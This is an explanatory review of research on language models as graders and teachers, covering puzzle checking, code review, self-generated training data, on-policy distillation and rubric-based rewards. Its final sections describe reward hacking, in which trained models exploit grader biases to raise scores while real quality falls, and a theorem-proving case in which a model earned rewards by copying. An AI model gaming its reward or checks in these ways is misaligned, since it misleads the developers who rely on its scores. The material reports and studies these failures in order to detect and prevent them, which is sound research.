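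| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with a program checking | GPT-4's false passes (of wrong solutions) | GPT-4's false fails (of correct solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

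A model that is too lenient on one task can be far too strict on another. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because of connections that didn't exist, and then replaced them with worse ones. Its raw accuracy was 72% because most of the colourings were wrong, but its balanced accuracy was 49%, no better than chance.

Self-checking didn't help GPT-4 in the Game of 24, even though it was much better at checking solutions than at finding them, with a balanced accuracy of 84%. Only about 5 of 100 first attempts were right. At the error rates in the table, GPT-4 would accept about 4 of those and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so most of the solutions it accepted would be wrong. In Blocksworld, where 40% of first attempts were right, a check of similar quality raised the success rate. Whether checking helps depends on both the grader and how often the solver is right.

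In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave models the apparently easier job of finding the first mistake in a short chain of reasoning. They collected 2,186 chains that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five simple tasks, including sorting words, arithmetic and keeping track of objects as they change places. In one example, the task was to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but the fifth listed all four words in the right order, so the final answer was correct despite the error in the reasoning.

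People without special expertise marked the chains for four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but when it answered yes or no for each step, it correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time. It scored 39.8% when it read the whole chain and named the faulty step. Models could usually correct a mistake once they were told where it was, so finding it was the harder part. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes the same difficulty with grade-school mathematics that most of the tested models could solve well, and the difficulty remained when the models were shown the solution.

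A solver can choose whichever method it handles best, but a grader has to follow the candidate's method and judge every step correctly. If a grader wrongly faults 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct ten-step solutions and 28% of correct 25-step solutions. Consistent with this, Tyen and colleagues found that models became worse at recognising reasoning chains with no mistake when they checked each step separately.

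A language model can check an answer more easily when the check consists of a few operations that the model performs reliably and actually carries out. A current model that writes out every connection in a small graph and compares the colours at its two ends should do far better than GPT-4 did. Checking is also easier when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. If a question has a single short answer, a grader that can solve it can produce that answer in a separate call, so grading need not be harder than solving. This doesn't work when many different answers are correct, as with colourings, plans and proofs, because a correct candidate may look nothing like the grader's own solution.

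### What current graders still get wrong

Most of these results come from models that are two or three years old, and newer graders do much better on some of the same tests. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two scores for each grader on *JudgeBench*, the test on which GPT-4o chose the correct answer 56.6% of the time. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5 and 80.5, and Gemma-4-31B scored 88.3 and 77.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower, at 71.4 and 66.9, but still well above GPT-4o. Newer models can probably answer more of the questions themselves, which would explain part of the gain. The grader also always has one correct answer to choose from, so a high score doesn't show that it would reject a wrong answer shown by itself.

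Language models wrote the answers in that test, which may have made them easier to grade than human work. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that leading graders were substantially worse at judging mathematical reasoning by real students than by models. Models tend to make mistakes that are familiar to other models, whereas a student may make one that a grader has rarely seen. A good result on model-written answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader can mark homework well.

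Graders can also disregard a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers to factual questions for ones that contradicted what the graders had learned in training. The graders often failed to follow the new references, even though they were instructed to. Disregarding a reference does no harm when the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a grader overrule a faulty reference and pass a correct answer. But if the facts have changed since a grader was trained, the grader may fail an up-to-date answer that matches the reference.

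When the reference is sound and the grader follows it, the grader's remaining errors may come from being too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a language model to grade GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against the official answers. The grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It passed only 3% of the answers that people had marked wrong but failed 15% of those they had marked correct. Some of the answers it failed were consistent with the official one but less specific. GPT-4 Turbo, in contrast, passed incomplete trivia answers too readily. A grader's instructions therefore need to state how complete an answer must be.

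## Programming puzzles and code: running an answer versus reading it

For some problems, a short program can do the grading. Stechly and colleagues relied on such programs, but each of their puzzles needed its own checker. Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021), in *Programming Puzzles*, made the checker the problem itself. A programming puzzle is a short function in the language Python, and any input that makes the function return True is a solution. This one, slightly reworded from their paper, asks for a string of digits that add up to 679:

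```
def f(digits, total=679):
    return sum(int(d) for d in digits) == total
```

Two automatic solvers and a person each wrote a short program that produces such a string.

| Solver | Program | String it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a statistical model) | `chr(49) * 679` | 679 ones |
| Transformer (a neural network) | `679 * str(1)` | 679 ones |
| Person | `int(679/9) * '9' + str(679 % 9)` | 75 nines and a 4 |

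All three pass, and so would a 4 followed by 75 nines, because the function only adds up the digits. A grader whose reference solution was 679 ones would have to work out that a 4 and 75 nines are also correct. The Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, can check the answer without a reference solution. As with graph colouring, checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. In another puzzle, the goal is to find a factor of a 60-digit number, and checking an answer takes one division.

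The interpreter runs the function exactly as written, so a carelessly written one still produces false passes. One puzzle asks for a string that contains the letter "o" 1,000 times but never twice in a row. Repeating "ox" 1,000 times solves it. A list of 1,000 separate "o"s isn't a string, but it also makes the function return True, so the researchers added a check on the answer's type.

Many tasks can't become puzzles. Schuster and colleagues excluded questions about images and everyday knowledge because no short program can check the answers. Some other tasks have to be changed first. For example, finding the shortest path through a network is hard to pose as a puzzle, so the puzzle's author works out a length beforehand and the solver has to find a path within it.

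The published collection had 397 problems, from simple exercises with strings to open questions in mathematics. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, solved 18% of them in one try and 80% within 1,000 tries. In a small study, 21 programmers had six minutes for each of 30 puzzles and solved 24.6 on average. Codex needed about 1,000 tries per puzzle to match the less experienced half. These results date from 2021 and are a poor guide to current models, but they show one advantage of a reliable check, which is that it makes 1,000 tries useful by picking out one that works.

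### Training on solutions that run

A model that can find out which of its answers are right can produce its own training data. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) tried this in four steps.

1. The model reads a prompt full of existing puzzles, without their solutions, and writes new ones. A filter removes duplicates, invalid code and puzzles with trivial solutions, such as a whole number from −10 to 100. About half of the new puzzles fail.
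2. The model tries to solve each remaining puzzle 128 times.
3. The interpreter runs every attempt, with a limit of one second, and discards the failures. If more than eight different solutions to a puzzle work, the researchers keep the eight shortest.
4. The researchers train the model on the remaining puzzles and solutions.

The researchers used three sizes of GPT-Neo, a freely available model, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model went through the loop twice, producing 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs in the first round and a million in the second. Codex wrote another million pairs, which the researchers used to train the GPT-Neo models because they could not train Codex itself.

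The test consisted of 228 puzzles that people had written. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. These are the results for the largest GPT-Neo model:

| Training data | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No puzzles | 7.5% |
| 635 correct solutions to puzzles by people | 10.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from the 125-million model | 15.4% |
| 1 million checked pairs from the 1.3-billion model | 18.9% |
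| 1 million checked pairs of its own | 20.6% |
| 1 million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

Training the model on its own puzzle-solution pairs raised its score from about 17 puzzles to 47. Training it on pairs from a model about a twentieth of its size still doubled the original score. The small model programmed poorly and couldn't have judged its own solutions reliably, but the interpreter did all the grading. A few correct solutions among many failures were enough, as long as the failures never reached the training data.

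In the two Codex rows, unchecked pairs raised the score by 14 percentage points, and checked pairs raised it by almost 31. But the check also removed every puzzle that Codex couldn't solve, so the checked puzzles were shorter and all had solutions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better puzzles and not only from correct solutions.

The model also learned far more from Codex's checked pairs than from its own. The researchers suggest that variety may explain this, since the larger models wrote a wider range of puzzles. Quantity mattered less, as the second round of the loop used 40 times as many pairs as the first but improved the results only a little.

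Running a solution in the interpreter doesn't show whether the puzzle is worth learning from. Haluptzok and colleagues point out that one could generate trillions of addition problems with correct answers, which would teach a model nothing outside arithmetic. Their filter for trivial solutions catches only the simplest cases. One of the generated puzzles asks for a text of exactly 282 characters that starts with "Hello, Salif", contains "But, but..." and ends with "You're great!". The model filled the remaining characters with rambling about freaky galaxies, and the interpreter accepted the answer.

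Some puzzles don't test what their author seems to have intended. One asks for a list of triangles with a perimeter of 5, but names the perimeter "side", and adds a rule about how each triangle may follow the one before. A list with a single triangle counts as correct, because the rule then has nothing to apply to and the interpreter checks only the conditions in the code.

### Choosing which puzzles to learn from

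*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses difficulty as a rough guide to a puzzle's value. A single model writes and solves the tasks, each of which consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces. Given some of these parts, the solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Any input that produces the right output passes, as with a programming puzzle.

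Python first checks that the task is sound by running the proposed program and rejecting it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different results on two runs. Two runs don't catch every program that behaves randomly. One that returns heads or tails with equal probability would give matching results half the time.

The model then tries to solve the task several times. Its reward for having written the task is

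reward = 1 − success rate,

except that the reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task that the model solves once in eight tries earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. A task that it always solves has nothing left to teach, and one that it never solves gives it no success to learn from.

The training started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and used no puzzles written by people. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model for writing code, improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. The combined average rose more for larger models, by 5.7 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

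It is less clear how much of this came from the reward for difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the training with the same 7-billion-parameter model and added a run that rewarded only solving tasks. It also proposed a different reward for creating tasks, arguing that two equally difficult tasks can exercise quite different skills.

| Reward for writing tasks | Coding tests | Mathematics tests |
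|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty (three runs) | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| *CompassPlay*'s reward (three runs) | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The reward for difficulty added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, though a single run without it is weak evidence.

*CompassPlay*'s own reward estimates what a task would teach. Training on a task changes the model's parameters in a particular direction, known as the gradient. The method calculates this direction for the new task and for a set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The gain of 2.7 points in mathematics is about the size of the usual variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.9 points), so confirming it would take more runs. The gain in coding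 was smaller but much steadier.

A more direct method is to train a copy of the model on some new tasks and see whether it improves. SOAR works this way. *CompassPlay* compared SOAR with its own gradient method and found that 20 steps of SOAR took 109 hours of processor time, while 200 steps of the gradient method took 95.

The gradient method can reward copying. In a version for theorem proving, where a proof assistant replaces the interpreter, the model was given a theorem as a reference and learned to copy it, often changing only the names. At one point, 96% of the proposals that qualified for a reward were near-copies. The proof assistant accepted them because their proofs were valid, so the researchers had to reduce the reward for proposals that resembled the reference.

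*CoSPlay* (2026) calls the gains from Absolute Zero's training limited for the computation they require, and uses no training itself. Its model writes several programs and several tests for the same problem, runs them against each other, and uses the number of passes to improve and select the programs. This takes much less computation, but the model also writes the tests, so they may be wrong too.

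### What tests miss

A puzzle needs only one answer, and its function checks that answer completely. But most programs have to work for every input they might receive, and a test suite (a collection of inputs with the results they should give) covers only some of them. If a bug affects 1% of inputs and a suite tries 50 inputs at random, the probability of missing the bug is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Programmers improve on this by choosing awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number, but they can test only the cases they think of.

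Even an input that runs the faulty code may not reveal the fault, because the error it causes can happen to cancel out. Software engineers call this coincidental correctness. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites two studies of it.

A check may also be too weak. In an example from *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a program has to find the largest number in a list, and a language model writes the condition that a correct result must meet. For the list 5, 2, 10, the model's condition accepted 20. A condition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list would accept 20, because it doesn't require the result to be in the list. A test can also reject correct programs, for example if it requires results in one order when the task allows any order.

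Language models now write many of these checks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that test scripts written by a model often tested very little, so its developers had a language model read each script and the record of its run. Developers can also find weak checks by running them, as *VerifierBench* does, on correct and incorrect solutions that the model did not have when it wrote the checks.

### Reading code without running it

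To test a change to a large project by running it, a developer has to install the right libraries and isolate the code so that it can't do any damage. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes reading the code as less work but also less reliable, since a grader that only reads may judge the code by its style instead of what it does.

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on faults in code, was an early attempt to train a model for this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid reviewers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The reviewers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT. They knew where the bugs were, so they could count how many a critique had found.

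CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred critiques by models to critiques by other people in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs and more false reports. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

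In one of the paper's examples, reading the code revealed a bug that a test could miss. ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's location started with those characters. The function would pass a test that tried one file in that folder and one in an unrelated folder. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in "/safedir2" would also get past the check.

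The code in that study was short, and people judged the critiques. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured graders against test results instead. It gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one correct answer and one wrong one, and asked them to choose the correct answer without running any code. Most of the pairs matched a program that passed every test with one that failed at least one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best grader, with an average accuracy of 82%. Models that didn't reason at length before answering did much worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose correctly 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

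Even the reasoning models had trouble scoring programs one at a time. When ten of them rated each program from 1 to 5, they gave the working program and the faulty one the same score in about half the pairs. Swapping the order of the two programs in a pair changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Deleting the comments, which the interpreter ignores, lowered average accuracy by about one point.

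Graders found it harder to spot mistakes in programs written by models that were better at programming. In one test, a grader had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one for the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 82% of problems when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but for only 42% when Gemini had written them itself. Gemini's preference for its own style can't be the main reason, because all 17 graders in the test did worse on Gemini's programs than on Claude's.

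### Following the code step by step

Much of what a program does depends on code elsewhere in the project. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two attempts to fix how Django, a system for building websites, prints the last two digits of a year before 1000. The first uses a function called "format", which in ordinary Python would turn the year 476 into "76". The second gets the digits by arithmetic. A grader that read only the two fixes concluded that they do the same thing. But the file that contains the code defines its own "format", which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number, so running the first fix would have revealed the problem immediately.

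Ugare and Chandra asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the two code fixes in each of 170 difficult pairs would get the same test results. The model could search the project's files but not run its code. Before answering, it had to complete a form that required it to state what each fix changes, follow the code through every test and predict each result.

| | Free reasoning | With the form |
|---|---|---|
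| Recognised pairs with the same results | 78% | 93% |
| Recognised pairs with different results | 79% | 83% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

The form mostly stopped the model from flagging differences that didn't matter. It helped less with the more dangerous error of judging two fixes equivalent when only one worked. The model still made this error in 17% of such pairs.

The grader did better when it had a known correct fix for comparison. On 200 randomly chosen fixes, half of them correct, its verdicts matched the test results 93% of the time. A single call that gave the model only the problem and the two fixes reached 86%, and a simple measure of text similarity reached 73%, with its threshold tuned on the same 200 fixes. The grader's errors came from not following the code far enough, guessing what an outside library does from its function names, and finding a difference but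 dismissing it.

As in the Game of 24, a grader with 93% accuracy may still accept too many faulty fixes if most attempts are wrong. If only 10 of 100 fixes are correct and the grader misjudges 7% of both the correct and the faulty ones, about 40% of the fixes it accepts will be faulty. Other developers are also building graders that gather information before deciding. *Dockerless* (2026) contrasts its grader, which uses tools to explore the project, with earlier trained graders that saw only a fixed prompt.

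### Too lenient or too strict

Models that grade code by reading it can miss real faults or report ones that aren't there. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether programs had certain faults, such as misuse of memory or a loop that might never end. Among the wrong answers that the researchers could sort, 1,069 missed a fault and 148 reported a nonexistent one. In 44% of the misses, the model did not consider the unusual input or sequence of events that triggers the fault. When asked whether a program always ends, models often showed only that it can end. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the wrong answers, so these figures also depend on a model's judgment.

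Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that language models have a strong tendency to reject correct code. They paired a correct program with a faulty one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each program met its description. The models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation. Asking for a correction as well also raised the rate of wrong verdicts.

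This seems to contradict Ugare and Chandra, whose grader improved when it had to write more. The order of the text may explain the difference. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict, whereas Ugare and Chandra's form required the evidence before the conclusion. Merely asking for faults and corrections may also have made Jin and Chen's models expect to find some. The models and tasks differed too, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that verdicts on code depend on the model, the type of task and the wording of the prompt.

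These false-pass rates can't be compared directly with a test suite's, because the studies often used tests to decide which programs were correct. Jiang and colleagues, and Ugare and Chandra, treat a program as correct if it passes its tests. By that standard a test suite makes no mistakes, and when a grader rejects a program for a real bug the tests missed, the rejection counts as a false fail. To measure how often each method accepts faulty code, researchers would need programs whose bugs they knew about independently of the tests, such as the programs with inserted bugs in the CriticGPT study.

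Running code and reading it lead to different kinds of grading error. A test suite can miss only faults that its inputs don't trigger, and if the program always behaves the same way, the verdict stays the same. A grader that reads the code may overlook a crash that the first test would have exposed, but it can also notice a security hole that nobody thought to test for. Jin and Chen propose combining the two methods by running code to check a model's objections. When a model rejects a program and offers a correction, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests based on the task description.

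## Using a strong model to teach a weaker one

The simplest way for a weaker model (the student) to learn from a stronger one (the teacher) is to copy its answers. This involves no grading, and its failures can be easy to miss. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on a broad mix of ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score dropped from 17 to 10 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

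The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. GPT-4 judged the students much as the crowd workers did, so grading with it wouldn't have exposed the problem. Copying worked better for a narrow skill. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, its score rose from 17 to 22.

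A teacher can also pass on its judgement, and there are four main ways to do this.

| What the teacher does | What the student gets | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses training examples | The examples with high ratings | The student's parameters | Useful examples are lost or bad ones kept |
| Writes explanations | Advice in its prompt | Usually only the prompt | The student follows bad advice |
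| Scores whole answers | One score per answer | The student's parameters | The student learns to exploit the grader's mistakes |
| Scores each token | One score per token | The student's parameters | The student copies the teacher's mistakes, or the scores don't separate good answers from bad |

### Choosing training examples

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 pieces of Python code by how much they would teach a beginner. They then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and used it to filter a collection of more than 35 billion tokens, keeping about 6 billion. A model with 350 million parameters solved 17.7% of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval after 36,000 training steps on the filtered code, compared with 12.2% after 96,000 steps on the unfiltered code.

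A single wrong rating does little harm here, since it only adds a poor example or removes a good one. A consistent bias in the ratings would matter more, because the classifier would apply it to the whole collection.

The researchers' main model, phi-1, also learned from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It scored 51% on HumanEval, while StarCoder, a model about 12 times its size, scored 34%. To check that phi-1's score didn't just reflect exercises that resembled the test, a separate team wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions from 0 to 10 without running them. Phi-1 got 52% of the points and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues took this as confirmation of the HumanEval result, but phi-1's lead had shrunk from 17 points to one. Partial credit may explain some of this, since HumanEval counts only programs that pass every test. A stricter check supports phi-1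 better. The researchers removed about 40% of the exercises, including any that looked even vaguely like a HumanEval task, and a retrained phi-1 still scored 45%.

### Writing explanations

A teacher model's explanations can help a student model without further training if they are added to the student's prompt. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), the student was Flan-T5-Large and the teacher was the larger Flan-T5-XL. The student answered 58% of a set of yes/no questions correctly with its own explanations and 63% with the teacher's.

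In another experiment, the student did best when the teacher explained only some of the questions. The teacher estimated how much each explanation would raise the student's confidence in the right answer, and started with those it expected to help most. Accuracy peaked at 71%, when the teacher had explained 40% of the questions. Explaining the final 20% lowered it from 69% to 63%, because the teacher was sometimes wrong. The peak is slightly inflated, since the teacher knew the correct answers when it chose what to explain. When it didn't know them and could explain a fifth of the questions, choosing this way added at most 2 points.

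Explanations can also help with later questions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6% when its prompt included examples explained by LLaMA-65B. Examples without explanations raised it to 59%, and examples explained by LLaMA-7B itself lowered it.

Saha and colleagues then reversed the method by having the teacher explain the questions on which it expected to help the student least or harm it most. The student had no way to check the explanations, and its accuracy fell to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of these questions.

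In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested programs written by a student model. When a program failed, either the student or a stronger model explained the fault. The student then used the explanation to write a new version, which the researchers also tested. The stronger model's explanations always worked better than the student's own. For example, GPT-3.5 repaired its programs more successfully with GPT-4's explanations.

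GPT-4 had room to improve as a teacher too. The researchers compared its explanations of 40 of its own failed programs with explanations written by 16 human programmers. GPT-4's repairs worked 33% of the time when it used its own explanations and 53% of the time when it used the programmers'. Its explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers, and none included any expression of doubt. But a bad explanation could only waste an attempt, because every repair still had to pass the tests.

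### Scoring whole answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores as rewards. To train a chatbot this way, developers ask people to choose the better answer in each of many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the rewards.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used Google's PaLM 2 Large instead of people to compare pairs of answers. The model compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. The student was the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and people judged its answers after training.

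| People's verdict on the trained student | Model feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred its helpful answers to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Rated its answers harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

People who compared the two trained students directly had no clear preference between them on summaries or helpfulness. The researchers estimated that model feedback cost less than a tenth as much as human feedback.

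A reward model learns from answers that the student wrote before training, so it may score less accurately as the student changes. Lee and colleagues therefore had the grader score each new answer directly, from 1 to 10. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred this student's summaries to those of a student trained with a reward model that had learned from the same grader.

One overall score still leaves the grader to decide what matters. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), every question has its own marking scheme, or rubric, of 7 to 20 criteria, which a strong model writes with a reference answer in view. A grader checks each criterion, and the reward is

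reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The grading scheme has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one about a common pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that applied the formula correctly to the patient's data but recommended all 780 units without a warning could still earn 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32, so training on these scores works only if safer answers earn more.

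Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| How the student learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall score | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Marking scheme by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
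| Marking scheme by a model with a reference | 35.9% |
| Marking scheme by people | 34.8% |

In the last three rows, the grader read the whole scheme and gave one score, which worked better overall than adding up weights. A scheme written without a reference was hardly better than the reference alone, so a large part of the benefit came from knowing a good answer.

These gains may partly reflect what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly, because it both provided the rewards and graded the test. Training on science questions also led to a relative gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice test, which is better evidence because the answers are fixed. When only some questions have fixed answers, developers can use both kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which the combination did better than either alone.

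### Scoring each token

A score for a whole answer doesn't show the student where it went wrong. On-policy distillation gives it a score for every token. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and reports how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward is

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Take the earlier question about the price of some books, where the subtotals are $100, $90 and $90. With invented probabilities, and treating each number as one token, the rewards might be:

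| Text so far | Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 90 + 90 = | 280 | 0.30 | 0.95 | +1.15 |
| 100 + 90 + 90 = | 295 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. The total is | 295 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Training makes 280 more likely and 295 much less likely after the equals sign. The last row has no penalty, even though the total is wrong, because anyone who had just written 295 would probably repeat it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows the same pattern with a real question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The teacher penalised the phrases where the student started to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

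Copying a teacher's answers also gives feedback on every token, but only on text the teacher wrote, so the student gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. The company compares copying to watching a chess grandmaster, ordinary reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, and on-policy distillation to having someone rate each of your own moves.

Its main experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base, which had reached 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, by copying 400,000 worked answers. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Assuming the earlier trend would have continued, the company estimated that reaching 70% by copying more answers would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the answers already existed. Qwen3's developers had reported a more direct comparison, in which both methods started from 55%. Reinforcement learning reached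 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

In another test, Thinking Machines Lab improved a model by reinforcement learning and then used the improved version to teach the original. The original caught up in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Reinforcement learning was still needed for the teacher to acquire the skill.

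Developers adopted the method quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 that describe it or close variants, and *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) cites KAT-Coder-V2, which combines five specialist coding models into one. In an experiment by LMSYS (2026), a student learned to reason more briefly without losing performance, though it received no reward for correct answers. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method at an earlier stage of training, where the teacher scores the student's continuations of ordinary texts.

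A stronger model can be a worse teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several Qwen3 teachers and found that the one with the highest test results taught least effectively. Effectiveness depended on whether a teacher's token scores distinguished the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. A teacher that reasons very differently from the student may assign low probability to everything the student writes, right or wrong.

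It may then be better to train the student on answers it wrote before training than on fresh ones. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) generated these answers once and reused them throughout, which worked better than the standard method when the student and teacher had little in common at the start. The paper's explanation is that the student otherwise drifts into text on which the teacher is a poor guide, especially in long answers.

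### Inheriting the grader's errors, or surpassing it

Whether a student inherits a grader's errors depends largely on whether those errors follow a pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the score down as

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random grading errors mostly average out over many answers. In Lee and colleagues' study, PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, compared with 78% for PaLM 2 Large. Yet when the Extra-Small grader was used to train a student of the same size, people preferred the student's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, nearly as often as with the large grader. If its errors were spread evenly, a grader that is right 62.7% of the time would still reward the better answer more often than the worse one, so the student would still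 improve, only more slowly.

When the task was to write helpful answers, the grader and the starting student were exactly the same model, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A model can therefore teach a student to write better answers than its own, if it recognises good answers more often than it produces them.

Bias doesn't average out, because the student can score higher by producing whatever the grader overrates. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with marking schemes like Gunjal and colleagues'. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had newly begun to mark as met were rejected by all three of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but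 stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

These errors hurt the student's performance on HealthBench. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the student kept rising. The student's HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training with the stronger grader.

But a stronger grader can't make up for a poor marking scheme. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, graders that saw no scheme preferred the student's answers from before training. The trained student's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The schemes mostly rewarded an answer for including things, so adding material raised its score.

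Developers can watch for such problems with a second grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from another family grade the student's answers every 20 training steps. If one grader is more generous by a fixed amount, the two sets of scores still rise and fall together. If the training grader's scores rise while the second grader's fall, the student is probably exploiting the training grader. To counter this, the method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the student never trains on quite the same scheme twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty schemes before training starts.

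Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They showed the student the marking scheme, had it answer, and measured how likely it was to give the same answers without the scheme. As long as this likelihood rises, the student is still learning what the scheme requires. The likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the panel of three models rated the student highest, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

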